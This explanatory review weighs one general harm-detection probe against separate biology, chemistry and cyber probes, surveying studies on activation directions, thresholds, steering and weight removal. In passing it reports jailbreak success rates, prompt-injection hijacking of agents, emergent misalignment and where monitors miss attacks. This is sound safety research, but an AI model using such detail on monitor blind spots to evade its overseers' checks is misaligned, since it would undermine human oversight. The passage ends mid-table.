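# One general harm probe or separate probes for biology, chemistry and cyber misuse

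## What a harm probe is and the two ways to build one

A harm probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a language model during a conversation and scores how likely the conversation is to be misuse, such as a request for help with making a nerve agent or breaking into a company's network. AI developers run such probes on the models they serve to the public, to back up the training that teaches those models to refuse. They could have another language model read every conversation, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that this can double the cost of the service if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the numbers that the probe reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on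 every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model in the same family, needs about 8 billion.

A developer who wants to detect biology, chemistry and cyber misuse can train one probe on harmful requests from all three fields, or a separate probe for each field. Which works better on real users' traffic depends on how a probe turns a conversation into a score and on how the developer defines success.

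### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. These vectors are the model's activations, and each one carries information about its token and the text before it.

A probe is a classifier trained on activations. The most common kind is linear, and its whole calculation is

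score = w·x + b

where x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in x by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The vector w is the harm direction: the score rises as x moves along w and stays the same as x moves at right angles to it. Developers often pass the score through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two exchanges. An exchange has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores. The simplest rule takes the average. Cunningham and colleagues average over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training, so that a single alarming word does not flag a whole exchange. Finally the developer picks a threshold, and the system flags any exchange that scores above it. A flag may block the answer, or it may send the exchange on to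 a more expensive classifier, an arrangement known as a cascade.

There are two usual ways to find w. The first subtracts the average activation of benign examples from the average activation of harmful ones, which gives the mean-difference direction. The second starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. It also accounts for how widely the examples scatter around their averages, so the two methods can give different directions on the same data.

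Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Three harmful cyber requests lie at (4, 3), (6, 1) and (5, 5), with an average of (5, 3). Three benign ones lie at (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 1), with an average of (2, 1). The mean-difference direction is then w = (3, 2), and b = −14.5 puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages. The request at (4, 3) scores 3×4 + 2×3 − 14.5 = 3.5, and the other harmful requests score 5.5 and 10.5. The benign ones score −7.5, −5.5 and −6.5, so a threshold of 0 separates the groups perfectly. A new request at (2, 4) scores −0.5, so the system would allow it at a threshold of 0 but flag it at −1.

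Recognizing harm is separate from deciding to refuse in a model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harm signal remains, so a direction that predicts refusal does not necessarily detect harm.

### Measuring a probe when misuse is rare

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful exchanges that the system flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign exchanges it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either. Researchers often prefer the AUROC, a single number that does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1, as in the example above.

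AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a harmful and a benign example. But a deployed probe works at one threshold, and when misuse is rare, that threshold has to be higher than nearly all benign scores. If 100 of a million exchanges were misuse, a rate assumed here for illustration, a probe with an FPR of 1% would flag 9,999 benign exchanges. Even if it also caught 90 of the 100 harmful ones, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. At an FPR of 0.1%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and the probe's value would depend on how much misuse it still caught.

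Now compare two probes on this traffic.

- Probe A scores 20 of the harmful exchanges above 99.9% of benign traffic, and the other 80 above 98.8% of it. Its AUROC is about 0.99.
- Probe B scores 70 of them above 99.9% of benign traffic, and the other 30 above only 83%. Its AUROC is about 0.95.

Probe A has a higher AUROC than probe B. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where each probe raises a thousand false alarms, A catches 20 cases of misuse and B catches 70.

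Published results show a gap of this kind. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe with an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a wider gap on AgentDojo, a test in which text planted in a tool's output is meant to hijack an AI agent. One probe ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 test cases in which the hijacking worked at least once. That sample is small and hijacking is not user misuse, but a misuse probe can also rank well and detect little for the same mathematical reason.

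For this reason, many studies report TPR at 1% FPR. Some also use a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low FPRs. For example, Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, compute it only between FPRs of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic axis. Such figures need a large benign set, the harmless examples on which researchers train or test a probe. With fewer than 100 benign examples, a single false alarm puts the FPR above 1%, and the tables in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) leave TPR at 1% FPR blank for test sets that small.

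Developers account for the rarity of misuse when they choose a probe's threshold. For their cyber-attack probe, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested a cascade in which the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges in Anthropic's production traffic to a second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A threshold that suits a first filter would block too many users if every flag led to a refusal.

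An FPR per message can badly understate the FPR per user. If a benign conversation gives the probe n independent chances to raise an alarm, each with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao calculates that this is 40% for p = 5% and n = 10. Alarms within one conversation are rarely independent, so the true figure in this example would usually lie between 5% and 40%.

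### One probe or one for each field

A general harm probe uses the same direction and threshold for every field. The alternative is a set of domain probes, each with its own direction and threshold, and the system flags an exchange if any of them fires. The domain probes can all read the same activations, so the extra computation is trivial. The two designs need different preparation, and a developer can combine them.

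Preparation starts with a written policy that defines what counts as harmful, which is used to label the training examples. Martin and Roger publish the policies they used for cyber and chemical harm. They trained language models as classifiers rather than probes, but a probe needs the same sort of labels. Under their cyber policy, the same technical question can be blocked or allowed depending on authorization and purpose. The policy blocks attempts to get into accounts or systems without permission, but allows penetration testing for a client, defensive work and study. Their chemical policy is based on the substance and the step involved. It flags any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponizing a Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even for a good purpose.

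A policy for a general probe has to either combine rules as different as these or use a more abstract criterion. McKenzie and colleagues chose an abstract one: their probe detects "high-stakes" interactions, which are those that might lead to significant harm. This category includes conversations with worried patients as well as attackers, so their probe is a useful example of the general design but an imperfect stand-in for a misuse detector.

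He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes on biological, chemical and generic high-stakes data. The biology and chemistry benchmarks used definitions informed by experts, while the generic data relied on broad, loosely specified rules that no expert had validated. He, Sel and colleagues suspect that probes that score a conversation as it unfolds did worse on the generic data because the rules were loose and the texts were much shorter.

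Harmful examples are scarce in real traffic, so developers mostly generate them. For a general probe, this can be largely automatic. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, invent situations, write user messages for them and rate the stakes of each from 1 to 10. They then dropped examples with ambiguous ratings in the middle of the scale and those that a simple word count could classify. For chemistry, He and colleagues had a language model break a written policy into single rules, then combined each rule with invented users and circumstances such as role-play or an appeal to authority. For every combination, they generated one harmful request and one legitimate question on a related topic. Martin and Roger used about 50,000 synthetic conversations for each field. A domain probe can be trained on far fewer examples if the labels are good. Kramár and colleagues trained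 their cyber probes on 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attack prompts that security specialists had curated and labelled.

Developers need to choose the benign examples as carefully as the harmful ones, because a probe learns whatever separates the two groups. If a biology probe is trained on weapons questions against everyday chat, the topic of biology separates the groups almost as well as harmfulness does, and the probe may flag a virologist's routine questions. He et al. saw similar false alarms when technical terms turned up in harmless conversations. Kramár et al. therefore had specialists collect benign security questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. A domain probe needs such examples for one field, while a general probe needs them for every field it covers.

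A probe's name does not determine what it detects. Martin and Roger trained a classifier only on cyber harm, with cyber-specific instructions, and it also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation. A probe trained on one field could similarly become more like a general probe, which might be welcome or might cause false alarms.

### Shared direction, ranking and threshold

Discussions of whether harm detection "generalizes" tend to run three questions together:

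- Does the model represent harm in different fields along the same direction?
- Does a probe trained on one field rank harmful requests above benign ones in another?
- Does the threshold chosen for one field still work in the other?

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. The toy cyber probe from above, with w = (3, 2) and b = −14.5, shows this. Suppose the biology requests are the six cyber requests with 3 added to the first number of each, as if biological vocabulary shifted every activation in the same direction. Suppose also that harmful chemistry requests lie at (0, 3) and (10, 3) and benign ones at (−3, 1) and (7, 1). In all three fields, the harmful average minus the benign average is (3, 2), so the harm direction is the same.

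| Field | Harmful scores | Benign scores | AUROC | FPR at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3.5, 5.5, 10.5 | −7.5, −5.5, −6.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Biology | 12.5, 14.5, 19.5 | 1.5, 3.5, 2.5 | 1 | 100% |
| Chemistry | −8.5, 21.5 | −21.5, 8.5 | 0.75 | 50% |

The probe ranks chemistry requests less accurately, even though the direction is shared, because the requests scatter so widely that the harmful and benign groups overlap. It ranks biology requests perfectly, but the cyber threshold flags every legitimate biologist. A threshold of 8 would fix that, but a developer would need to measure benign biology traffic to find it.

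A probe can also work well in a field where harmful and benign requests differ along another direction. If they differed by (2, −1), which is about 60 degrees from the cyber probe's direction of (3, 2), the cyber probe would still score the harmful requests 4 points higher on average. If the examples varied little within each group, it would rank every harmful request above every benign one.

Thresholds can fail even without a change of field. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20% on new tasks from the same benchmark. Resetting a threshold requires data but no retraining. Gao gives the minimum number of independent benign examples needed to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate stays within a limit α as log 0.05 / log(1 − α). That comes to 59 examples for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The examples have to come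 from the kind of traffic the probe will run on.

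## Whether the directions for different harms coincide

If requests for help with pathogens, nerve agents and malware all shifted a model's activations in the same direction, probes for biology, chemistry and cyber misuse would be nearly identical, and a developer would lose little by training one general probe. Researchers have tested this by building a direction for each of many kinds of harm and measuring the angles between them. The results range from almost complete overlap to angles of about 50 degrees. Much of this variation comes from how they built the directions, especially which benign prompts they used and which tokens' activations they read. Most of the categories are broad, such as fraud, violence and hate, so the findings apply to biology, chemistry and cyber only by analogy.

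### Fifty-five probes with one dominant direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) report the highest estimate of overlap in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They used a dataset of harmful questions sorted into 55 subcategories, including weapons, data theft, employment scams and racial hate. For each subcategory, they trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using ten harmful prompts and ten benign prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. All 55 probes shared the same benign prompts. The probes read the output of the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that carries information between tokens, at every token of a prompt.

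On held-out data from the same sources, the probes had a mean accuracy of about 0.90 and a mean AUROC of about 0.97, with little difference between subcategories. Shah and colleagues then measured how many independent directions the 55 weight vectors contained. They used a singular value decomposition, which rewrites a set of vectors as combinations of perpendicular components. The first component is the line that lies closest to all the vectors, the second is the best line at right angles to it, and so on. Each component has a singular value σ, and σ² is the amount of the vectors' total squared length, or energy, that lies along it. The effective rank is the smallest number of components that together hold a chosen fraction τ of the energy:

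K = min { m : (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ }

The rank K was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last when τ was set at 95%. The result was weaker on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, where K fell to 1 only at lower values of τ.

### What a rank of one implies about the angles

Suppose each of the n weight vectors is the sum of a shared part of length a and a private part of length b, with every private part at right angles to the shared part and to the other private parts. Any two vectors then have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones) of

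c = a² / (a² + b²)

The first component points along the sum of all the vectors. It holds na² + b² of the energy, and each of the other n − 1 components holds b². Since the total is n(a² + b²), the first component's share is

(na² + b²) / (n(a² + b²)) = c + (1 − c)/n

For 55 vectors and a share of 95%, this gives c ≈ 0.95. The typical angle between two probes would be about 18 degrees, and each private part would be less than a quarter as long as the shared part. Real probes will not split so neatly into shared and private parts, but a similar conclusion holds without that assumption. The first component's share always equals the average squared cosine between that component and each vector, with longer vectors given more weight. At a share of 95%, a typical vector is therefore about 13 degrees from the first component.

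The table applies the formula to 55 vectors with other amounts of overlap.

| Cosine between any two directions | Angle | Energy in first component | Effective rank at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1.8% | 53 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 60.7% | 49 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 80.4% | 42 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 90.2% | 28 |
| 0.94 | 20° | 94.1% | 10 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 95.1% | 1 |

Effective rank can change sharply when the cosine between directions changes only slightly. It falls from 10 to 1 as the cosine rises from 0.94 to 0.95, so a layer with an effective rank of 10 might hardly differ from a layer with a rank of 1. Directions with a cosine of 0.8 still have a lot in common, but their effective rank is 42.

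Chance cannot explain the result on Llama. Its activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and two random vectors with that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The 55 probes therefore have something in common, though it may not be harm.

### How a shared benign set makes directions agree

The algebra is simplest for mean-difference directions. Let μₖ be the average activation for harm k, μ₀ the average for the benign set, and m the average of all the μₖ. Then

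μₖ − μ₀ = (m − μ₀) + (μₖ − m)

The first bracket is the same for every harm. It contains every difference between the benign prompts and the harmful prompts as a group, including topic, tone, length and format as well as harmfulness. If the harms shared only a difference in format from the benign set, and that difference were 4.4 times as long as the part specific to each harm, every pair of directions would have a cosine of 0.95.

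Such differences can be trivial. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared Alpaca with AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a classifier using only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting any directions.

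A small benign set adds a second problem. Ten prompts give only a rough estimate of the average benign activation, and the error in that estimate enters every direction. Imagine drawing all the prompts, "harmful" and benign alike, from a single pile, so that there is no real difference to find. Each direction would then be eₖ − e₀, where eₖ is the random error in one category's average and e₀ is the error in the shared benign average. With ten prompts on each side the two errors are about equally long, and in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular. Any two directions would have a cosine of about

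|e₀|² / (|eₖ|² + |e₀|²) = 1/2

So 55 meaningless categories would produce a first component with about half the energy. Shah and colleagues fitted their probes by gradient descent, so this calculation applies to them only roughly. Half is also well below 95%, so something systematic must account for the difference.

The probes seem to respond to more than harm. Shah and colleagues ran several probes over 300 snippets of web text and listed the ten highest-scoring words for each. The lists for the weapons probe and the data-theft probe, taken from different layers, shared nine words, including "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "experience". These have little to do with weapons or stolen data and look more like the vocabulary of news reports. The probes also gave high scores to harmless sentences, such as one about a chef's "cooking weapons" (0.92 out of 1) and one about a "threat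 of thunderstorms" (0.85).

The parts unique to each probe don't seem to correspond closely to categories of harm either. Shah and colleagues clustered the probes' weight vectors and compared the clusters with the dataset's own broader groupings. The part that all the vectors share cancels out of the distances between them, so the clusters depended mainly on the unique parts. The clusters matched the groupings about as well as chance would predict. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a random match and 1 for a perfect one, averaged 0.0003 over the layers and never exceeded 0.072. Ten prompts per subcategory may be too few to reveal what is particular to each harm.

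Shah and colleagues also combined the 55 probes into one detector that flagged a prompt if any probe did. They tested it on 100 harmful prompts from another dataset, HarmBench, and 100 school mathematics problems. Its mean accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The detector rarely flagged the mathematics problems, but at the early and late layers it missed many of the harmful prompts. It did better at the middle layers and much worse on Qwen2. If the shared direction had been a clean measure of harm, it should have been easy to distinguish the harmful prompts from the mathematics problems.

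A better test would give each harm its own benign prompts on the same topic. Differences in format and subject matter would then largely cancel within each pair, and the directions for different harms would agree only if harmfulness itself shifted the activations the same way. Drawing a fresh sample of Alpaca prompts for each harm would take less work, but it would remove only the random error.

### What remains after removing a direction

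A probe can score highly even if other directions also separate harmful from benign prompts. For each probe, Shah and colleagues subtracted the part of every activation vector that lay along the probe's direction, then trained a new probe on what was left. Mean accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and mean AUROC from 0.97 to 0.96. The new directions also resembled one another. Their effective rank was 1 in every layer at a τ of 84%, but not in any layer at 95%.

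Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test on four small instruction-tuned models and got a very different result. Mean AUROC fell to 0.598 after the removal, and on two of the models the new probe did little better than chance. The mean was 0.78 when the activations were read at a different position.

The two studies used different models and different parts of the network, and they also removed different directions. Llorente-Saguer deleted the mean-difference direction, which gives the harmful and benign training examples the same average. Shah and colleagues deleted the weight vector of a fitted probe, which usually leaves part of the difference between the averages.

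The toy cyber requests from the previous section show how much this can matter. The harmful ones are at (4, 3), (6, 1) and (5, 5), and the benign ones are at (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 1). The first number alone separates them perfectly, so a fitted probe might well point along (1, 0). If a researcher deletes that direction, the second number still ranks the requests with an AUROC of 0.83. If the researcher deletes the mean-difference direction (3, 2) instead, the AUROC along the remaining line is 0.56.

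High accuracy after a removal is therefore weak evidence that harm has a rich internal structure. It does show that several directions can detect the same harm, so a biology probe and a cyber probe could point in different directions and still detect the same thing.

Shah and colleagues also deleted directions from Llama's activations while it answered 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench test. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 89% of the unmodified model's answers as safe. Deleting all 55 directions raised this to 91%, as did deleting only the dominant one. A change of two answers in 100 is too small to show that there is a single direction, although Shah and colleagues took the matching results as support for one.

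Steering, which means shifting the activations along a chosen direction, had a larger effect. At the best setting along the dominant direction, all 100 answers were safe, and accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell slightly. The success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for finding jailbreaks, fell from 94% to 50%, but on Qwen2 it stayed at 100%.

The study did not include steering along a random direction of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the effect depended on harm. Such controls can change the result. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a harm direction at first reversed 23% of the model's judgments, but it reversed none in a repeat with matched lengths and a random direction for comparison.

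### Harm categories over the training of Olmo 3

With more prompts per category, some structure appears. In a 2026 report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace studied 39 published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, saved at different points during its training. They used the seven most common categories in BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts: discrimination, hate speech, drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each category had 1,000 training prompts, a hundred times as many as Shah and colleagues used. At each checkpoint, Maruyama and Pace computed a mean-difference direction for each category against Alpaca prompts, and another for all seven categories pooled, which is the counterpart of a general probe.

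The seven directions shared a component but never merged. The directions for drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster. Hate speech and discrimination were further out, and privacy was the furthest from the rest. This arrangement persisted in the finished model. Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the pooled direction, but they remained apart from it.

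Of the seven categories, drugs and weapons is probably the closest to chemical misuse, and privacy violation is probably the closest to cyber misuse, which also involves getting at other people's data. If these resemblances held, a pooled direction would suit chemistry better than cyber. But this is a guess from loosely related categories, and Maruyama and Pace's checks give reasons to doubt that the gap between privacy and the other categories reflects harm.

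Part of the pattern was present before training, when the model had random weights and had learned nothing about harm. Even an untrained model turns each word into its own vector, so categories with similar vocabulary have similar average activations. Any agreement between directions at that point must therefore come from the wording or form of the prompts. The pattern changed most between the start of training and step 100,000, and was mostly stable afterward. Training clearly changed the pattern, but these comparisons can't separate what the model learned about harm from the effect of the wording.

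Detection scores had the same flaw. Even near initialization, the directions separated harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts with a very high AUROC. Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, which lowered the early AUROC in some categories from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. It stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy, so some cue other than meaning must have remained. They then tried benign prompts that other researchers had made by replacing a prompt's harmful content and keeping its structure. The untrained model scored close to chance on these, and the scores rose over training much as one would expect if the model were gradually learning to represent harm.

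### How the choice of token changes the direction

Researchers have to reduce a prompt's activations to one vector before they can compute an average. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of doing this on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Max-pooling keeps the highest value of each coordinate across all tokens. The other method uses only the vector at the last token before the model begins its answer.

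Llorente-Saguer extracted harm directions from four instruction-tuned models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer, using two methods that pool activations differently. With the same prompts and layer, the two methods gave directions an average of 73 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.3. Both directions still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones, even when applied to activations pooled the other way. A model therefore has no single harm direction independent of the extraction method, and the angle between a biology direction and a cyber direction means little unless the same method produced both.

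Part of the 73 degrees may come from the difference between harm and refusal. To show that models encode the two separately, Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole input, after the markers that the chat format adds. That final token is also the last token in Llorente-Saguer's comparison. The harm and refusal directions had an average cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2, and Reblitz-Richardson reports 0.16 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

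Zhao and colleagues tested the harm and refusal directions by following each prompt with a question that asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was told to answer "Certainly" or "No". When they steered harmless prompts along the harm direction, the model began to answer "Certainly". When they steered along the refusal direction, it mostly kept answering "No", which was correct, though a refusal might also begin with that word.

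Zhao and colleagues also computed harm and refusal directions for separate risk categories, using the same dataset as Shah and colleagues. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harm directions for the other categories. The corresponding figure for the refusal directions was 0.89. The harm directions also differed by category in Llama 3 and, to a lesser degree, in Llama 2.

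A developer who trained every probe at the last token could therefore conclude that all harms look alike, when the similarity is mainly between refusals. The benign set probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.6 and 0.89, because sharing a benign set raises both numbers. For the same reason, harmfulness alone may account for less overlap than 0.6 suggests.

This differs greatly from the near-parallel probes that Shah and colleagues found in Llama. One likely reason is the model, since their results were weaker on Qwen2. They also trained on every token of a prompt, including words such as "how" and "the", which may carry little information about the type of harm. Zhao and colleagues read only the end of the instruction, when the model has processed the whole request.

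The effect of steering also depended on which category the harm direction came from. Zhao and colleagues steered a model against different harm directions on harmful prompts about hate, harassment and violence, and measured how often it called the prompts harmless. It did so 100% of the time with either the category's own direction or the one for adult content, 52% with the average of all the categories, and 32% with the direction for political campaigning. These numbers come from one test category in one model, at the best layer for each direction.

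A general probe may still work if the directions for different harms have a cosine of 0.6. Suppose biology, chemistry and cyber had mean-difference directions of equal length with a cosine of 0.6 between each pair. By the formula for the first component, the average of the three would have a cosine of √(0.6 + 0.4/3) ≈ 0.86 with each. The gap between harmful and benign scores on a general probe along that average would then be 86% as large as the gap along each field's own direction, compared with 58% if the three directions were perpendicular. The effect of this loss depends on how widely benign scores scatter. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even a small loss could cause many harmful requests to fall below the threshold.

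Zhao and colleagues suggest that a detector generalizes better when the directions for different harms are similar. They built a classifier, Latent Guard, that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for 100 harmful examples and for 100 harmless ones. On harmful texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset, the Llama 2 version correctly flagged 80% to 94%, depending on the category, while the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions flagged 20% to 53%. They attribute the difference to the greater similarity of the harm directions in Llama 2.

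Their results on another dataset, ToxicChat, suggest a simpler explanation. The Llama 2 version correctly passed only 35% of the safe messages there, while the other two passed 80% or more. A classifier that flags most messages will catch a lot of unfamiliar harm whether or not the directions for different harms coincide. Adding a few examples from the category under test, such as 50 examples of sexual content, raised the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions to between 83% and 96%.

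### Separating shared directions from field-specific ones

Cosine similarity treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Two probes can differ greatly along a direction where nothing varies and still give almost the same scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with the Mahalanobis cosine,

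cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / ( √(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B) )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The result is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Take w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), whose ordinary cosine is −0.8. If the first number in the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83. The probes look almost opposed, yet they rank most examples in a similar order.

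Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to tell true statements from false ones in five domains: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They added tests in which the model lied, for example by changing a correct answer to agree with the user. Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. If harm probes behave similarly, the cosines in the studies above are only moderately good predictors of transfer between fields.

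Poor transfer between domains doesn't rule out a good general probe. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement did little better than chance at detecting lies told to please the user. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, so there was a shared direction that training on one domain at a time had not found. Similarly, a cyber probe might fail on biology even though a probe trained on both would succeed.

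To separate the general directions from the specific ones, Ying and colleagues used a method called Stratified INLP, which erases information in two stages.

1. They train a probe on all the domains pooled, delete its direction from the activations, and train another on what remains. Repeating this gives a series of perpendicular directions that each work across domains.
2. They delete all of those general directions and then repeat the procedure on one domain at a time. What these later probes find is specific to a domain, provided that they work there and fail elsewhere.

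There were both general and domain-specific directions. Each of the first five general directions had high accuracy in every domain. After four of them were removed, probes trained on a single domain were still accurate there but fell towards chance in the others. Ying and colleagues, using a different erasure method, also found directions that worked in some domains and not in others. Steering with the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering with the general direction made it slightly worse.

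A developer could run the same procedure on biology, chemistry and cyber requests. Each field would need benign prompts that match its harmful ones in topic and form, because the first stage keeps anything that separates the two groups in every field. If Alpaca were the only benign set, the first "general harm" direction could simply detect Alpaca's style. A biology probe that still worked after the second stage would show that the model has some information particular to biological misuse, though this might only duplicate what the general directions provide. To test whether a separate biology probe is justified, the developer would have to add it to the general probe and count how many more harmful biology requests the two caught together at the same false-positive rate.

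## What changes when shared harm components are altered

Measuring directions shows what a classifier can read from a model's activations, but not whether the model uses that information. Final punctuation alone separated AdvBench's harmful prompts from Alpaca's almost perfectly, yet a model would presumably treat the same request the same way with or without a full stop. Researchers can test for use with an intervention, in which they change one part of the model and see which behaviour changes. If changing a part found with malware requests also changes how the model handles hate speech requests, the two kinds of request share something that affects the model's output.

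A probe can work well on information that the model never uses, but it is safer to monitor components that the model needs to write a harmful answer. An attacker can remove a suspicious word from a request, but can't get a harmful answer without those components. If they were common to all fields and inactive during legitimate work, a general probe could monitor them.

### Removing weights found with one kind of harm

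Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for this machinery in three open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They worked on the models' weights, the fixed numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next. They collected harmful answers and gave each weight W the score

I = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer, averaged over many examples. Setting the weight to zero changes L by about −I. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so removing it would raise L by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely.

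They set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for answering Alpaca's everyday instructions. This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. They then applied jailbreaks and used an automated classifier to score how willing and specific the answers were, from 0 to 1.

Harmfulness fell sharply in all three models, while most general abilities changed little. Under the strongest attack, with the models' ability to refuse disabled, the best settings reduced harmfulness by 82% to 95% on validation prompts and lowered trivia test scores by at most five percentage points. The effect was smaller on a separate dataset, where Llama's harmfulness score under the same attack fell from 0.67 to 0.35. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model did almost nothing.

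To test across categories, Orgad and colleagues chose weights using one kind of harm and measured the effect on another. They first removed prompts that belonged to both. When they went from malware to privacy violation, for instance, they dropped requests for malware that steals personal data. The categories were malware, physical harm, privacy violation, adult content and hate speech.

The effect carried over between almost all pairs of harm types. Weights identified using malware answers were also needed to produce hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers measured this with refusal disabled, so it was not simply a rise in refusals. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped substantially with each other, but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia questions.

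This is better evidence of sharing than the angles between probes, but it has a similar weakness. The comparison for every category used the same benign set, Alpaca. The filter could therefore keep weights that help produce any feature common in the harmful answers and rare in Alpaca, even if that feature is not harmful. Comparing the harmful weights with those for trivia questions does little to exclude this, because trivia answers differ from illicit instructions in many ways besides harm. A closer control would use weights found with legitimate answers on the same topics.

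The shared components also seem to depend on how developers trained the model. In a version of Llama that had not yet had safety training, the same five-point limit on lost trivia accuracy allowed a reduction of only 47.5%, compared with 92.2% in the finished model under the same attack. In Olmo 3, with refusal disabled and a ten-point limit, the reduction rose from 38.5% after the model had learned to imitate good answers to 94.1% after a further stage that trained it to prefer good answers to bad ones. Other things changed between these stages, so safety training may not be the whole cause. If it is, the fields that share a component may be the ones in which the developer taught the model to refuse. The five test categories included malware but nothing from biology or chemistry.

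Some bad behaviour depends on weights other than those for harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice in one area starts giving bad answers to unrelated questions. Removing the weights for harmful answers before this training reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally. Removing weights chosen specifically for emergent misalignment worked much better, often even when they were identified using bad advice from a different area.

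### Whether the model still recognizes harm

A probe depends on the model's ability to represent harm, not its ability to write a harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested four abilities separately: generating harmful content, refusing harmful requests, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harm by answering yes or no. The table gives the results before and after they removed the weights for harmful answers. In every test except refusal, they supplied the opening words of the answer because the altered models often refused even to discuss harmful requests.

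| Measure | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after | Qwen 14B before | Qwen 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
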